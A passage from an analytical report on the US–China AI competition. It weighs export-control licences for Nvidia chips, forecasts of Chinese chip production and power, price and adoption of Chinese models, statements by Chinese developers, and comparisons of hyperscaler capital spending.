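| CNAS | Almost 900,000 | More than twice as much | Under 450,000 |
| IAPS | 890,000 | An increase of over 250% | Under 360,000 |
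| IFP | Up to 1 million | About four times as much | About 250,000 |

A million H200s would be equivalent to about 75 per cent of China's 2026 production on McGuire's December estimate and 250 per cent on his lower January estimate. A US licence therefore matters more to China if it can make fewer chips itself.

A rough calculation shows why these analysts care more about licences than about American budgets. If the United States has 75 per cent of the world's compute and gets 75 per cent of what factories produce in 2026, it would end the year with about 29 million H100e. China had about 1.4 million at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. If it added only 400,000 of its own in 2026, the ratio would be about 16 to 1. If China also bought a million H200s, the ratio would fall to about 10 to 1. If American companies bought a fifth fewer chips in 2026 instead, it would fall only to 14 to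 1. If Huawei produced 1.3 million H100e, the H200s would lower the ratio from 11 to 1 to 8 to 1. These figures leave out chips that China smuggles or rents in 2026, which would make the H200s matter somewhat less.

IFP also estimates how much such sales would reduce American supply. Making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both use the same memory. The United States would then lose 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gained. For a million H200s, the American loss would be 1.7 million H100e, or about 6 per cent of the American total above, so most of the change in the ratio would still come from China's gain.

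McGuire is more worried about the precedent. He estimates that if BIS applied the same 50 per cent formula to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, China could buy 2.5 million GB300s in 2027 and raise the compute it installed that year by more than 1,000 per cent.

Chinese companies have received far less than the cap allows. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). Nvidia needed American permission to sell the chips, and it also had to wait for import approval from Beijing.

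### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) expresses the effect of export controls on chips as months of lead. In its first scenario, the US government tightens the controls and enforces them well. Chinese chipmakers remain years behind, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

In the other scenario, the government leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. China's chip industry is still weak, but Chinese AI developers stay within a few months of the frontier by using American chips, including ones in data centres abroad, and by distilling American models. China also adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Because American chips meet much of China's demand, Chinese companies can export older chips and sell cheap AI services around the world.

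Anthropic estimates the American lead in 2026 to be "at least several months", so its bad scenario is fairly close to the present situation. The good scenario accounts for most of the difference between the two, because policy would have to lengthen the lead to two to four times the Institute for Progress's estimate of 6.5 months.

That requires the US government to stop most smuggling, offshore access and distillation, and Chinese factories to remain unable to make advanced chips and HBM in volume. Like the AI Futures Project, Anthropic thinks researchers need compute to find better algorithms, and it adds that AI models are doing more of the research. This would make the American advantage grow over time.

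Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under stricter controls, but it does not explain how it gets from this ratio to a lead of 12 to 24 months. If compute grows 3.4 times a year, the rate Dean expected for the leading developer, a follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute would be almost 24 months behind. A 12-month lead would require only 3.4 times as much compute as the follower. The lead could therefore reach 24 months only if China neither pools its chips nor saves much compute by learning from American developers, but it could still be 12 months if China does some of both.

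The paper asks for three kinds of policy:

- **Chips:** tighter rules on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement.
- **Models:** a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and easier sharing of information about them among American developers and the government.
- **Exports:** government support for selling American AI hardware and models abroad.

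Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in all three, because its rivals would have less compute and a harder time copying its models, and the government would help it find customers. It also rents large amounts of compute, which could cost more if Chinese buyers took some of the supply. Outsiders can't check its 12-to-24-month estimate the way they can check its claims about chip production, and the estimate should be treated cautiously because it comes from Anthropic. Its production figures for Huawei match McGuire's high estimate and so add no independent support.

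Supporters of export controls also disagree about how soon the controls would lengthen the lead. RAND argues that controls do more to limit how many models a country can develop and how many people can use them than to prevent it from training one very good model. CSIS thinks China can gather enough chips for a leading developer in the near term, but will struggle once a single model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. If so, strict controls might add little to the lead by 2028 and much more afterwards.

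### Lost sales and Chinese self-sufficiency

The main objection is that controls take revenue from American chipmakers and give Chinese companies a reason to pay for a domestic replacement. Nvidia has made parts of this case. It reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restrictions, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank (ITIF 2025). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that US restrictions had cut its share of the Chinese market nearly in half. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales, Nvidia called the decision "a thoughtful balance that is great for America" (quoted in Moretti 2026, *U.S. chip policy on China*).

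ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues more fully that each sale takes money from a Chinese competitor, helps pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips and keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. ITIF opposes the 25 per cent fee because it weakens these effects. CSIS's *Export Controls* also says that the controls led China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips.

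Supporters of controls answer that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. The Congressional Research Service dates the national plan for a world-leading chip industry to 2014, eight years before the first broad chip rule, but China might have pursued that goal more slowly without the controls. A better reply is that Huawei most needs better chipmaking machines, which money from Chinese customers can't easily buy. McGuire argues that without better machines, SMIC is stuck with a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

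IFP adds that H200 exports would increase China's compute and probably do little to slow its domestic chip industry. Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, so they could buy from both Huawei and Nvidia. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese hyperscaler who dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency, although someone who wants to buy American chips has a reason to say so.

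The revenue argument is weaker when Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes. Huang said in March 2026 that he expected at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and would still be short of supply. If so, new chips made for China would mostly replace chips for other customers. The H200s already in stock are an exception, because few customers elsewhere were buying that generation in late 2025, when Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 of them. At the Chinese price, 700,000 chips come to about $19 billion, some of which Nvidia might not earn elsewhere.

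In 2025 Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. McGuire thinks it was almost certainly bargaining for better chips. But it may also have been willing to accept less compute to guarantee customers for Huawei. In that case, export licences would not keep Chinese developers as dependent on Nvidia as ITIF hopes, and would change the compute ratio less than McGuire calculates.

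The objection is more persuasive over a longer period. Guaranteed customers could help Huawei produce more chips in the 2030s than it would have with Nvidia as a competitor, even if the controls leave China with less compute until then. That possible increase matters less to someone who expects the decisive advances in AI before 2030 than to someone who expects them later.

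## The view that China can catch up while spending less

People often conflate three arguments for China. The first is that tight export controls could keep China short of chips for the rest of this decade without deciding who leads, if the most important advances in AI come later. The second is that China can build and power data centres more easily than the United States. The third, made by some analysts, is that China is competing for something other than the strongest model. An analyst can accept one argument and reject the others, and they don't all imply that China will have the best models.

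### If the decisive advances come in the 2030s

The AI Futures Project expects the United States to stay ahead through 2028, but it agrees that China would be in a strong position if AI didn't start to speed up its own development until the 2030s. An *AI 2027* author has given China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, in both compute and the ability of its best models. The author thinks that by then China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and the United States would be running short of power.

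Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Chan told Congress in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026) that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype, but that practical use was probably years away. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese contacts at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 expected a usable Chinese machine in about five years. That would be around 2031, whereas the schedule that CSIS attributes to Huawei had volume production starting in 2027.

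China has made more progress with other chipmaking equipment. Its leading supplier, Naura, makes almost every kind of tool except lithography machines. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that sales by the five largest Chinese suppliers have grown by about 36 per cent a year since mid-2024, while the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China have fallen by 3 per cent a year. But foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the market, and Chinese factories need them to service their existing machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would force the Netherlands and Japan to restrict this servicing.

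How soon China can supply its own advanced chips depends partly on American policy. The AI Futures Project thinks China could make them in large numbers in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its controls poorly. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s.

China would then need several more years to make up for the chips it couldn't get. Suppose the United States has five times as much compute as China at the end of 2030, as the AI Futures Project's newer figures imply, and American compute then grows 25% a year, the rate Europe 2031 forecasts for the world. If China added as much compute as the United States every year from 2031, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1 by the end of 2032 and 1.5 to 1 by the end of 2034. Matching American additions that early would be difficult if China had only just built a usable EUV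 machine. So the argument probably holds only if the decisive advances come in the mid-2030s, while the AI Futures Project now expects them between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The years around 2030 could be especially hard for China. CSIS thinks China may by then struggle to gather enough chips for a single frontier model, and chips made with Chinese EUV machines would not yet be available.

CSIS also warns against assuming that China must copy ASML. Huawei is reportedly exploring a different light source, based on electron beams, and Chinese researchers could look for chip materials other than silicon. CSIS notes that experts have misjudged lithography before. In the 1980s, IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography because they thought optical methods were near their limit. But this example can also discourage China from trying alternatives, since IBM and Bell Labs made their mistake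 by betting on an unconventional method. None of the alternatives CSIS lists is close to producing AI chips in volume.

The argument from time also assumes that an American lead in 2030 wouldn't keep growing by itself. Rhodium Group notes that frontier developers are starting to use their models to build the next ones. If this greatly speeds up research, a country that is behind in the late 2020s may be unable to catch up even after it has enough chips. China has much more to gain from waiting if the effect is small.

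### Spare electricity and a shortage of chips

China generates far more electricity than its data centres use, but it has less data-centre capacity than the United States. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* (2026) gives International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited by the ratings agency Moody's. The growth rates and ratios below are calculated from these figures.

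| Data-centre capacity | End of 2025 | 2030 forecast | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 GW | 100 GW | 1.9 times |
| China | 28 GW | 67 GW | 2.4 times |
| US-to-China ratio | 1.9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | |

China's data centre capacity grows at a faster rate in this forecast, but its gap with the US widens from 24 to 33 gigawatts. The figures include data centres not used for AI, so they are a poor measure of either country's AI compute.

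Rhodium Group estimates that China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 if it had the equipment to fill them. That is more than double the capacity Rhodium projects for the United States. Much of the electricity could come from existing coal plants, most of which run well under half the time.

China would lose some of this advantage because its chips are less energy-efficient. Huawei's CloudMatrix system, built from Ascend 910C chips, needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power. At that rate, 280 gigawatts would provide as much computing power as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, which Rhodium Group still considers enough to match total American compute in 2030. If both countries devoted the same share of their capacity to AI, the IEA forecast would imply an American advantage of 1.5 to 1 in 2030, or 3.7 to 1 if China used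 only Huawei's systems (our calculation).

But China doesn't have nearly enough chips to use all the power Rhodium Group thinks it could supply. Dean expected American AI data centres to need about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2027. If the United States then had the equivalent of 75 million H100s, each H100 equivalent would need about 0.7 kilowatts. The same computing power from Huawei's chips would need about 1.7 kilowatts. McGuire's high estimate of Huawei's 2027 production was 2.1 million H200 equivalents. Running all of them would take about 3.5 gigawatts, which this report calculates is little more than 1 per cent of Rhodium Group's figure. Even if this calculation is wrong by a factor of three, more power stations wouldn't give China more compute in 2027.

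Cheap construction has the same problem. Moody's reports that Chinese companies spend much less per megawatt on buildings and cooling, and that regional governments offer them land, subsidies and faster approvals. Suppose chips make up half the cost of a data centre and a Chinese company saves a third of the other half. The same total budget would pay for a fifth more chips, along with the buildings and cooling they need, but only if the company could buy those chips. Moody's and Rhodium Group both conclude that chips are what limit China.

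China's spare power could still help it if the United States ran short of electricity. Rhodium Group expects equipment backlogs, permits and queues for grid connections to limit new American supply through 2030. But only a severe shortage would change the compute ratio much. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China, half its chips would have to sit idle for the ratio to fall to 5 to 1. American companies could run some of those chips in other countries, and advanced nuclear and geothermal plants could ease the shortage in the 2030s.

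Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* suggests that China's energy base and central planning may let it expand faster in the long run. This is plausible once China can get enough chips. Electricity therefore strengthens the case that China could catch up over time, but it helps little while chips are scarce. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks many accounts of China's advantages mistakenly treat resources as though they were already useful capabilities.

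### A race for adoption and industry

Chan argues that comparing compute misses much of what China is trying to do. He says Chinese policymakers mainly want efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in factories, vehicles and robots, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. He grants that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered.

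China's official targets support his description. The government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Rhodium Group calls these goals vague and hard to measure. Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

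Chinese models are also popular with developers who pay for each request. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that they received about 48 per cent of requests on OpenRouter, a platform offering models from many companies, in one week of October. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 per cent. Anthropic's part of that was only about 4 per cent (by calculation), and OpenRouter's figures leave out customers who buy directly from an AI company. The figures therefore probably reflect demand among price-conscious programmers better than demand across the whole market.

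Price is the main attraction. DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents for a million input tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, compared with $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But models differ in how many tokens they use to finish a job. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* cites a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model for about the same result. The cost of a finished task is therefore more informative. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) gives these costs:

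| Model | Developer | Cost of the website |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Alibaba | $4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $4.35 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $11.91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $48.99 |

Most of the models built a fully working site. The Chinese models were far cheaper than Anthropic's best one, but OpenAI's budget model cost about the same as Alibaba's. One task isn't enough to show which country's models are cheaper, but the result weakens the idea that only Chinese companies can compete on price. The founder of Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut his monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of the company's work to a Chinese model. He said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem.

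Wide adoption takes a lot of compute because every request uses some. A country that trains fewer models but serves more people could need more chips in total. Heim adds that a country with less compute loses economies of scale in deploying its models. Users already notice the shortage. The Hindustan Times article describes interruptions and slow service from Chinese developers at busy times. Open weights let Chinese models spread abroad without using China's chips, since a company such as Airbnb can run them on its own servers. But this doesn't help Chinese factories and hospitals, which need compute at home.

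China's strongest position is in physical industry, where its advantages don't depend on having the largest training run. Chan points to its supply chains for batteries, sensors and electric vehicles, many of which also serve robot makers. The Chinese robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. China is also the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials that Rhodium Group lists, and could slow American manufacturers by withholding magnets or batteries.

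But a robot also needs software trained to handle unfamiliar objects. Graylin considers this software the real weakness of Chinese robotics and the part most exposed to chip restrictions. He recommends measuring progress by software instead of the number of robots sold. Chan says that Tesla and Google's Waymo are widely considered the leaders in self-driving cars. So compute still matters in this race, though less than in the race for the best model.

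CSIS describes a Chinese strategy that resembles Chan's account but aims to compete at the frontier. China would reorganise its bureaucracy and gather at least 100,000 chips in large clusters so that one Chinese developer could match the leading American ones. It would hide its progress, perhaps by placing data centres at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where their electricity use would be less noticeable. CSIS thinks the United States might then not discover a major advance until one or two years later. China would also look for algorithms that need less compute. The strategy would still require frontier training compute, though less than the national totals suggest.

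China's leading developers haven't abandoned that contest either. Tang Jie, founder of the Beijing developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), told his staff in July 2026, "Anything short of the summit is failure." His plan includes models that train themselves, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. ByteDance's chief executive told employees in August that the company would accept a weaker position for now to build a stronger technical foundation, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026). Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI. His argument is therefore more convincing as an account of government policy than of what these companies want.

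How much China could gain from adoption depends on how much better the best models become. If cheap models can soon do most useful work, a country that uses them widely may benefit more than one with a slightly better model. If the best models bring large military or scientific advantages that cheaper ones can't provide, wide adoption would not make up for being behind.

### What Chinese developers say about catching up

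In January 2026, several of China's leading developers discussed their prospects at a conference in Beijing. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". He said that Chinese open-weight models had attracted a lot of praise, but most American models were closed, and success in open source made the gap look smaller than it was.

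Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, gave a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called that "already very optimistic". He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. American companies could use much of theirs for research on new models, while his team needed most of its own just to meet existing commitments.

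Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought China was quite likely to catch up because its companies could quickly reproduce a method once someone had shown that it worked, and because it had plenty of electricity. But he said China would need more people willing to try unproven ideas and, if compute became the bottleneck, a breakthrough in lithography.

Tang sounded more confident in June. Elon Musk had written that a Chinese rival to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, would probably arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Shen, in *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic’s Fable 5?*, takes this to mean that the rival would arrive before the end of 2026.

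Zhipu released GLM-5.2 between the two remarks. The research firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world on a broad set of tests, and a comparable Western model was only about four months older. Results on tests with secret questions were less consistent. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind on one and a year behind on another, but it beat a two-month-old OpenAI model on a new test of office work. The day before the release, the US government had banned non-Americans from using Fable 5 and Anthropic had switched it off for everyone, which gave customers abroad a new reason to want a Chinese alternative.

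Tang also had a new model to promote in June, and he was answering an easier question than Lin. Lin had estimated the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world around 2030, whereas Tang predicted when China would match a model that Anthropic had already released. Fable 5 came out in early June, so a Chinese equivalent by the end of the year would be less than seven months behind. The Institute for Progress had estimated a lead of about that length, so Tang's reply is consistent with China staying equally far behind.

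The shortage of compute persisted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors while raising money that the biggest gap with the United States "lies in resources", according to meeting minutes cited in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, are more cautious, describing the comments that circulated online as widely attributed to him.

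For a few months, events seemed to support Tang. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Bloomberg Businessweek judged that it nearly matched Anthropic's best model. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent in October, the smallest on record.

By late November the gap looked much wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The gap grew partly because the index had added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Zhipu had also reportedly postponed releases after the United States tightened rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware suggests that China could fall as much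 as nine months behind.

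## How wide the spending gap is and what the money buys

Most forecasts put 2026 spending by the big American technology companies between $750 billion and $840 billion. Forecasts for China range from $84 billion to $220 billion, so the size of the gap depends mainly on what a forecaster counts as Chinese spending.

### The main projections

Moody's Ratings, which tracks the capital spending of the six largest American spenders, projects that American spending in 2026 will be roughly six times Chinese spending. News reports differ slightly on its projections for China. Crowdfund Insider gives $140 billion for 2026 and $165 billion for 2027, while Caixin Global gives a range of $140 billion to $165 billion for each year. The sixfold gap fits Crowdfund Insider's 2026 figure better.

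Heffernan attributes figures of $764 billion for the US and $102 billion for China to Goldman Sachs. Both are close to the bank's mid-2026 figures in *AI大战*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) supports the US figure with an analyst consensus of $794 billion. Ramesh's *Wall Street expects US artificial intelligence spending to top $1 trillion* (2026) gives a similar Goldman figure for the US and a much lower figure for China, for which it names no source.

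The investment manager Capital Group's figure falls between Moody's and Goldman's, according to Lee in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates AI capex alone. The highest total for China, reported in The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, comes from a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Chinese think tank. The ratios in the table are calculated from the spending figures, except for Rhodium Group's and CF40's 8 to 1, which restate percentages and fractions from those sources.

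| Projection | Year | American spending | Chinese spending | What counts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 2026 | Over $785 billion (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave) | $140 billion (leading technology companies) | All capex | 5.6 to 1 |
| Moody's | 2027 | Nearly $1 trillion (same six) | $165 billion (same group) | All capex | 6 to 1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | Over $750 billion (the same companies without CoreWeave) | $100 billion (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu) | All capex | 7.5 to 1 |
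| Ramesh | 2026 | $757 billion (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta) | $84 billion (companies including Alibaba and Tencent) | Capex for the US, AI infrastructure for China | 9 to 1 |
| Capital Group | 2026 | $791 billion (major technology companies) | $118 billion (their Chinese counterparts) | All capex | 6.7 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | 2026 | No total | $139 billion (China) | AI capex | 5 to 6.7 to 1 |
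| CF40, large companies | 2026 | No separate total | One-eighth of the American level | All capex | 8 to 1 |
| CF40, whole country | 2026 | $840 billion | $220 billion | For China, $160 billion of capex and $60 billion for training and running models | 3.8 to 1 |

The CF40 team gets ratios of US to Chinese spending of both 8 to 1 and about 4 to 1 for the same year. If its American total is $840 billion in both comparisons, large Chinese technology companies account for about $105 billion, close to Goldman's figure. Adding capex by everyone else in China brings the Chinese total to $160 billion and the ratio to about 5 to 1. Adding another $60 billion for training and running models lowers the ratio to 3.8 to 1.

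That final addition makes the comparison uneven, because The Korea Times gives no equivalent figure for American developers. Some of the $60 billion may also pay for chips already counted in capex. When one Chinese company rents chips from another, the owner's purchase is capex and the renter's fee is a cost of training or running models. Rent for chips in foreign data centres would add to the total, but the article doesn't list it separately. About 5 to 1 is therefore a better estimate of the national gap, while 7 or 8 to 1 is the gap between the largest companies.

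When Goldman Sachs published *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* in November 2025, the Chinese total was 15 to 20 per cent of what the bank expected American hyperscalers to spend. By June 2026 Goldman had raised its Chinese forecast to $100 billion, but it had raised its American forecast proportionally more, so the Chinese total had fallen to about 13 per cent of the American one.

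### ByteDance's plan for 2026

Much of the uncertainty about Chinese spending comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It isn't publicly listed, so outsiders learn its plans mostly from people who speak to journalists.

In December 2025, Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance had a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan, about $23 billion. In spring 2026, GMT8 Press' *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* put the plan at more than 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion. In late May, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* reported that the company was discussing spending up to $70 billion and would pay for much of it from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. But in August, NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2* still gave the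 figure as 200 billion yuan.

These reports may not all count the same spending. Bloomberg described the new level as more than double the previous year's, but $70 billion would be more than three times the roughly 150 billion yuan that Pandaily reported ByteDance spent in 2025. Bloomberg's sources may have used a broader definition of capex, or $70 billion may have been the top of a wide range.

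The choice between $30 billion and $70 billion for ByteDance's spending could explain most of the difference between Goldman's and Moody's totals. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and 131.9 billion in the second. If they keep up the second quarter's pace for the rest of the year, they will spend about $69 billion in 2026. Adding $30 billion for ByteDance gives $99 billion, almost exactly Goldman's total, while adding $70 billion gives $139 billion, which matches the totals from Moody's and Rhodium Group.

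This arithmetic doesn't show how any of them reached their totals. Moody's may also count other companies, though it does cite the Bloomberg report. One private company's unconfirmed plan can move the ratio between about 7.5 to 1 and 5.5 to 1.

### Recent results and forecasts for 2027

Reported spending is firmer evidence than planned spending. From April to June 2026, Alibaba's capital expenditure was 67.7 billion yuan (about $10 billion), up 75 per cent from a year earlier. Tencent's rose 176 per cent to 52.8 billion yuan, and Baidu's nearly tripled to 11.4 billion yuan. The three together spent about $20 billion. Caixin Global reports that in the same quarter Alphabet spent $44.9 billion, Microsoft $31.9 billion and Meta $31.1 billion. Alphabet alone therefore spent more than twice as much as the three Chinese companies combined.

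Lee cites a total of $164.9 billion for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google in the quarter, more than eight times the Chinese total. Including ByteDance would lower the ratio to about 6 to 1 if it spent one-fourth of 200 billion yuan in that quarter, or to 4.4 to 1 if it spent one-fourth of $70 billion.

Chinese spending doubled in a single quarter, so one quarter is a poor guide to a year. Goldman expected more of the spending to come in the second half, according to AASTOCKS's *G Sachs*. Alibaba is also spending faster than it planned. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years. By June 2026 it had spent 194 billion in five quarters, and at its latest pace it would spend the rest in under nine months.

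Forecasts for 2027 differ more on the American side than those for 2026:

- Moody's expected nearly $1 trillion for its six companies. On 1 December 2026 it raised this to more than $1 trillion, and its 2026 estimate to $800 billion, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026).
- Goldman expected $1.2 trillion for the five hyperscalers, against a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).
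- S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) has the highest figure.

Moody's projects $165 billion for China, and Rhodium Group projects $193 billion. The ratio of American to Chinese spending ranges from 5.2 to 1, using the lowest American forecast and the highest Chinese one, to 7.9 to 1, using the highest American and the lowest Chinese. The forecasts for 2027 therefore give little reason to expect the gap to close, though it could widen or narrow.

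American companies may find it hard to keep raising their budgets this fast. Moody's estimates that its six companies will spend $800 billion in 2026, well above the $644 billion in cash flow, after dividends, that they generated in the year to June, so they will have to borrow more. Goldman expects growth in hyperscaler capex to slow from about 100 per cent in 2026 to 54 per cent in 2027 and 12 per cent in 2028, according to Al Bayan's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027*. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows consensus forecasts almost flat from 2027 to 2030, at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year. If that is right and Chinese budgets keep growing, the ratio of US to Chinese spending would start to fall after 2027.

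### What capex totals hide

Only part of American capex goes into AI. According to 卜 in *8000亿资本开支不是顶*, hyperscalers were already spending more than $150 billion a year before the AI boom. Subtracting that from the $794 billion consensus leaves about $640 billion, which is 6.4 times Goldman's total for the four Chinese companies. But the Chinese companies were also spending on ordinary cloud services and online shops before the boom, and a fair comparison would subtract that too. IEEE ComSoc tied about 75 per cent of an earlier American total to AI. Applying that share to both countries would give the same ratio as comparing their total capex.

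AI capex covers data centres and power as well as chips. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* projects $765 billion of AI capex for 2026, with $494 billion (about 65 per cent) for compute, $232 billion for data centres and $39 billion for power. That total is based on projections for Nvidia's sales, so its closeness to the hyperscaler total is partly coincidence. ByteDance's first plan set aside 85 billion of its 160 billion yuan, or 53 per cent, for AI processors. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because Goldman's compute category may also include servers and networking equipment.

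Some of the money pays for compute that hasn't arrived. NextFin News reports that Tencent paid out about 59.3 billion yuan in capex between April and June, of which 51.4 billion was prepayment for computing power. The chips may not be running until much later. Prepayments make Chinese compute look larger than it is in the year of payment and smaller in the year of delivery.

Goldman estimates that about 70 per cent of the hyperscalers' capex goes to projects in the United States, 15 per cent to Asia and 9 per cent to Europe. After excluding foreign sites and spending unrelated to AI, and adding smaller companies, it puts AI investment inside the United States at $581 billion in 2026. That figure suits a question about American economic growth, but it is too low for a forecast of which country's developers will lead, because American companies can also use their data centres abroad.

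Company totals leave out more of the national effort in China than in the US. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* notes that state-backed telecoms companies and many smaller firms do part of China's construction, which makes the total harder to track. Goldman adds that the Chinese government plans to put 2 trillion yuan into a national computing network between 2026 and 2030, though Lee describes the plan as unfinished. Spread evenly, that would be about $60 billion a year. Adding it to the four companies' $100 billion would reduce the American advantage from 7.5:1 to 4.7:1. The true effect is probably smaller, since state money may pay for projects that these companies would otherwise have built.

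Capex understates compute spending in both countries because companies also lease data centres and chips. When a technology company leases a data centre, the developer pays the capex and the company pays rent for years afterwards. Moody's counted about $1.2 trillion of data-centre leases at the six American companies, including more than $820 billion for leases that hadn't begun. Chinese companies' capex likewise leaves out the chips they rent abroad.

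Goldman also argues that capex exaggerates China's disadvantage because Chinese data centres cost much less to build. By its figures, China had 60 per cent as much data-centre capacity as the United States in mid-2025. But these figures, like the IEA's, include data centres not used for AI.

### How much compute a dollar buys

Chinese buyers also get less computing power for their money. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at an assumed price of about $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at about $20,000. The Huawei figure is an informed guess because the company has not published a reliable price.

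| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $40,000 | $20,000 | |
| Four-bit operations per second | 13,500 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 6.75 times |
| Four-bit operations per second, per dollar | 0.34 trillion | 0.10 trillion | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 8 terabytes | 4 terabytes | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth per second, per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes | 0.2 gigabytes | None |

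Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory, often limits how fast a model generates answers, because the chip must read the model's parameters again for each token. For that work, a Chinese company could get as much performance per dollar from Huawei as an American company gets from Nvidia. For training or processing a long prompt, the Chinese company would get less than a third as much.

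Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per dollar rises to 5 times if the 950DT costs $30,000 and falls to 1.7 times if it costs $10,000. The parity in bandwidth applies only to the 950DT, which Epoch AI expects to make up about 320,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei produces in 2026. Half the total will be the 950PR, a cheaper variant with only 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

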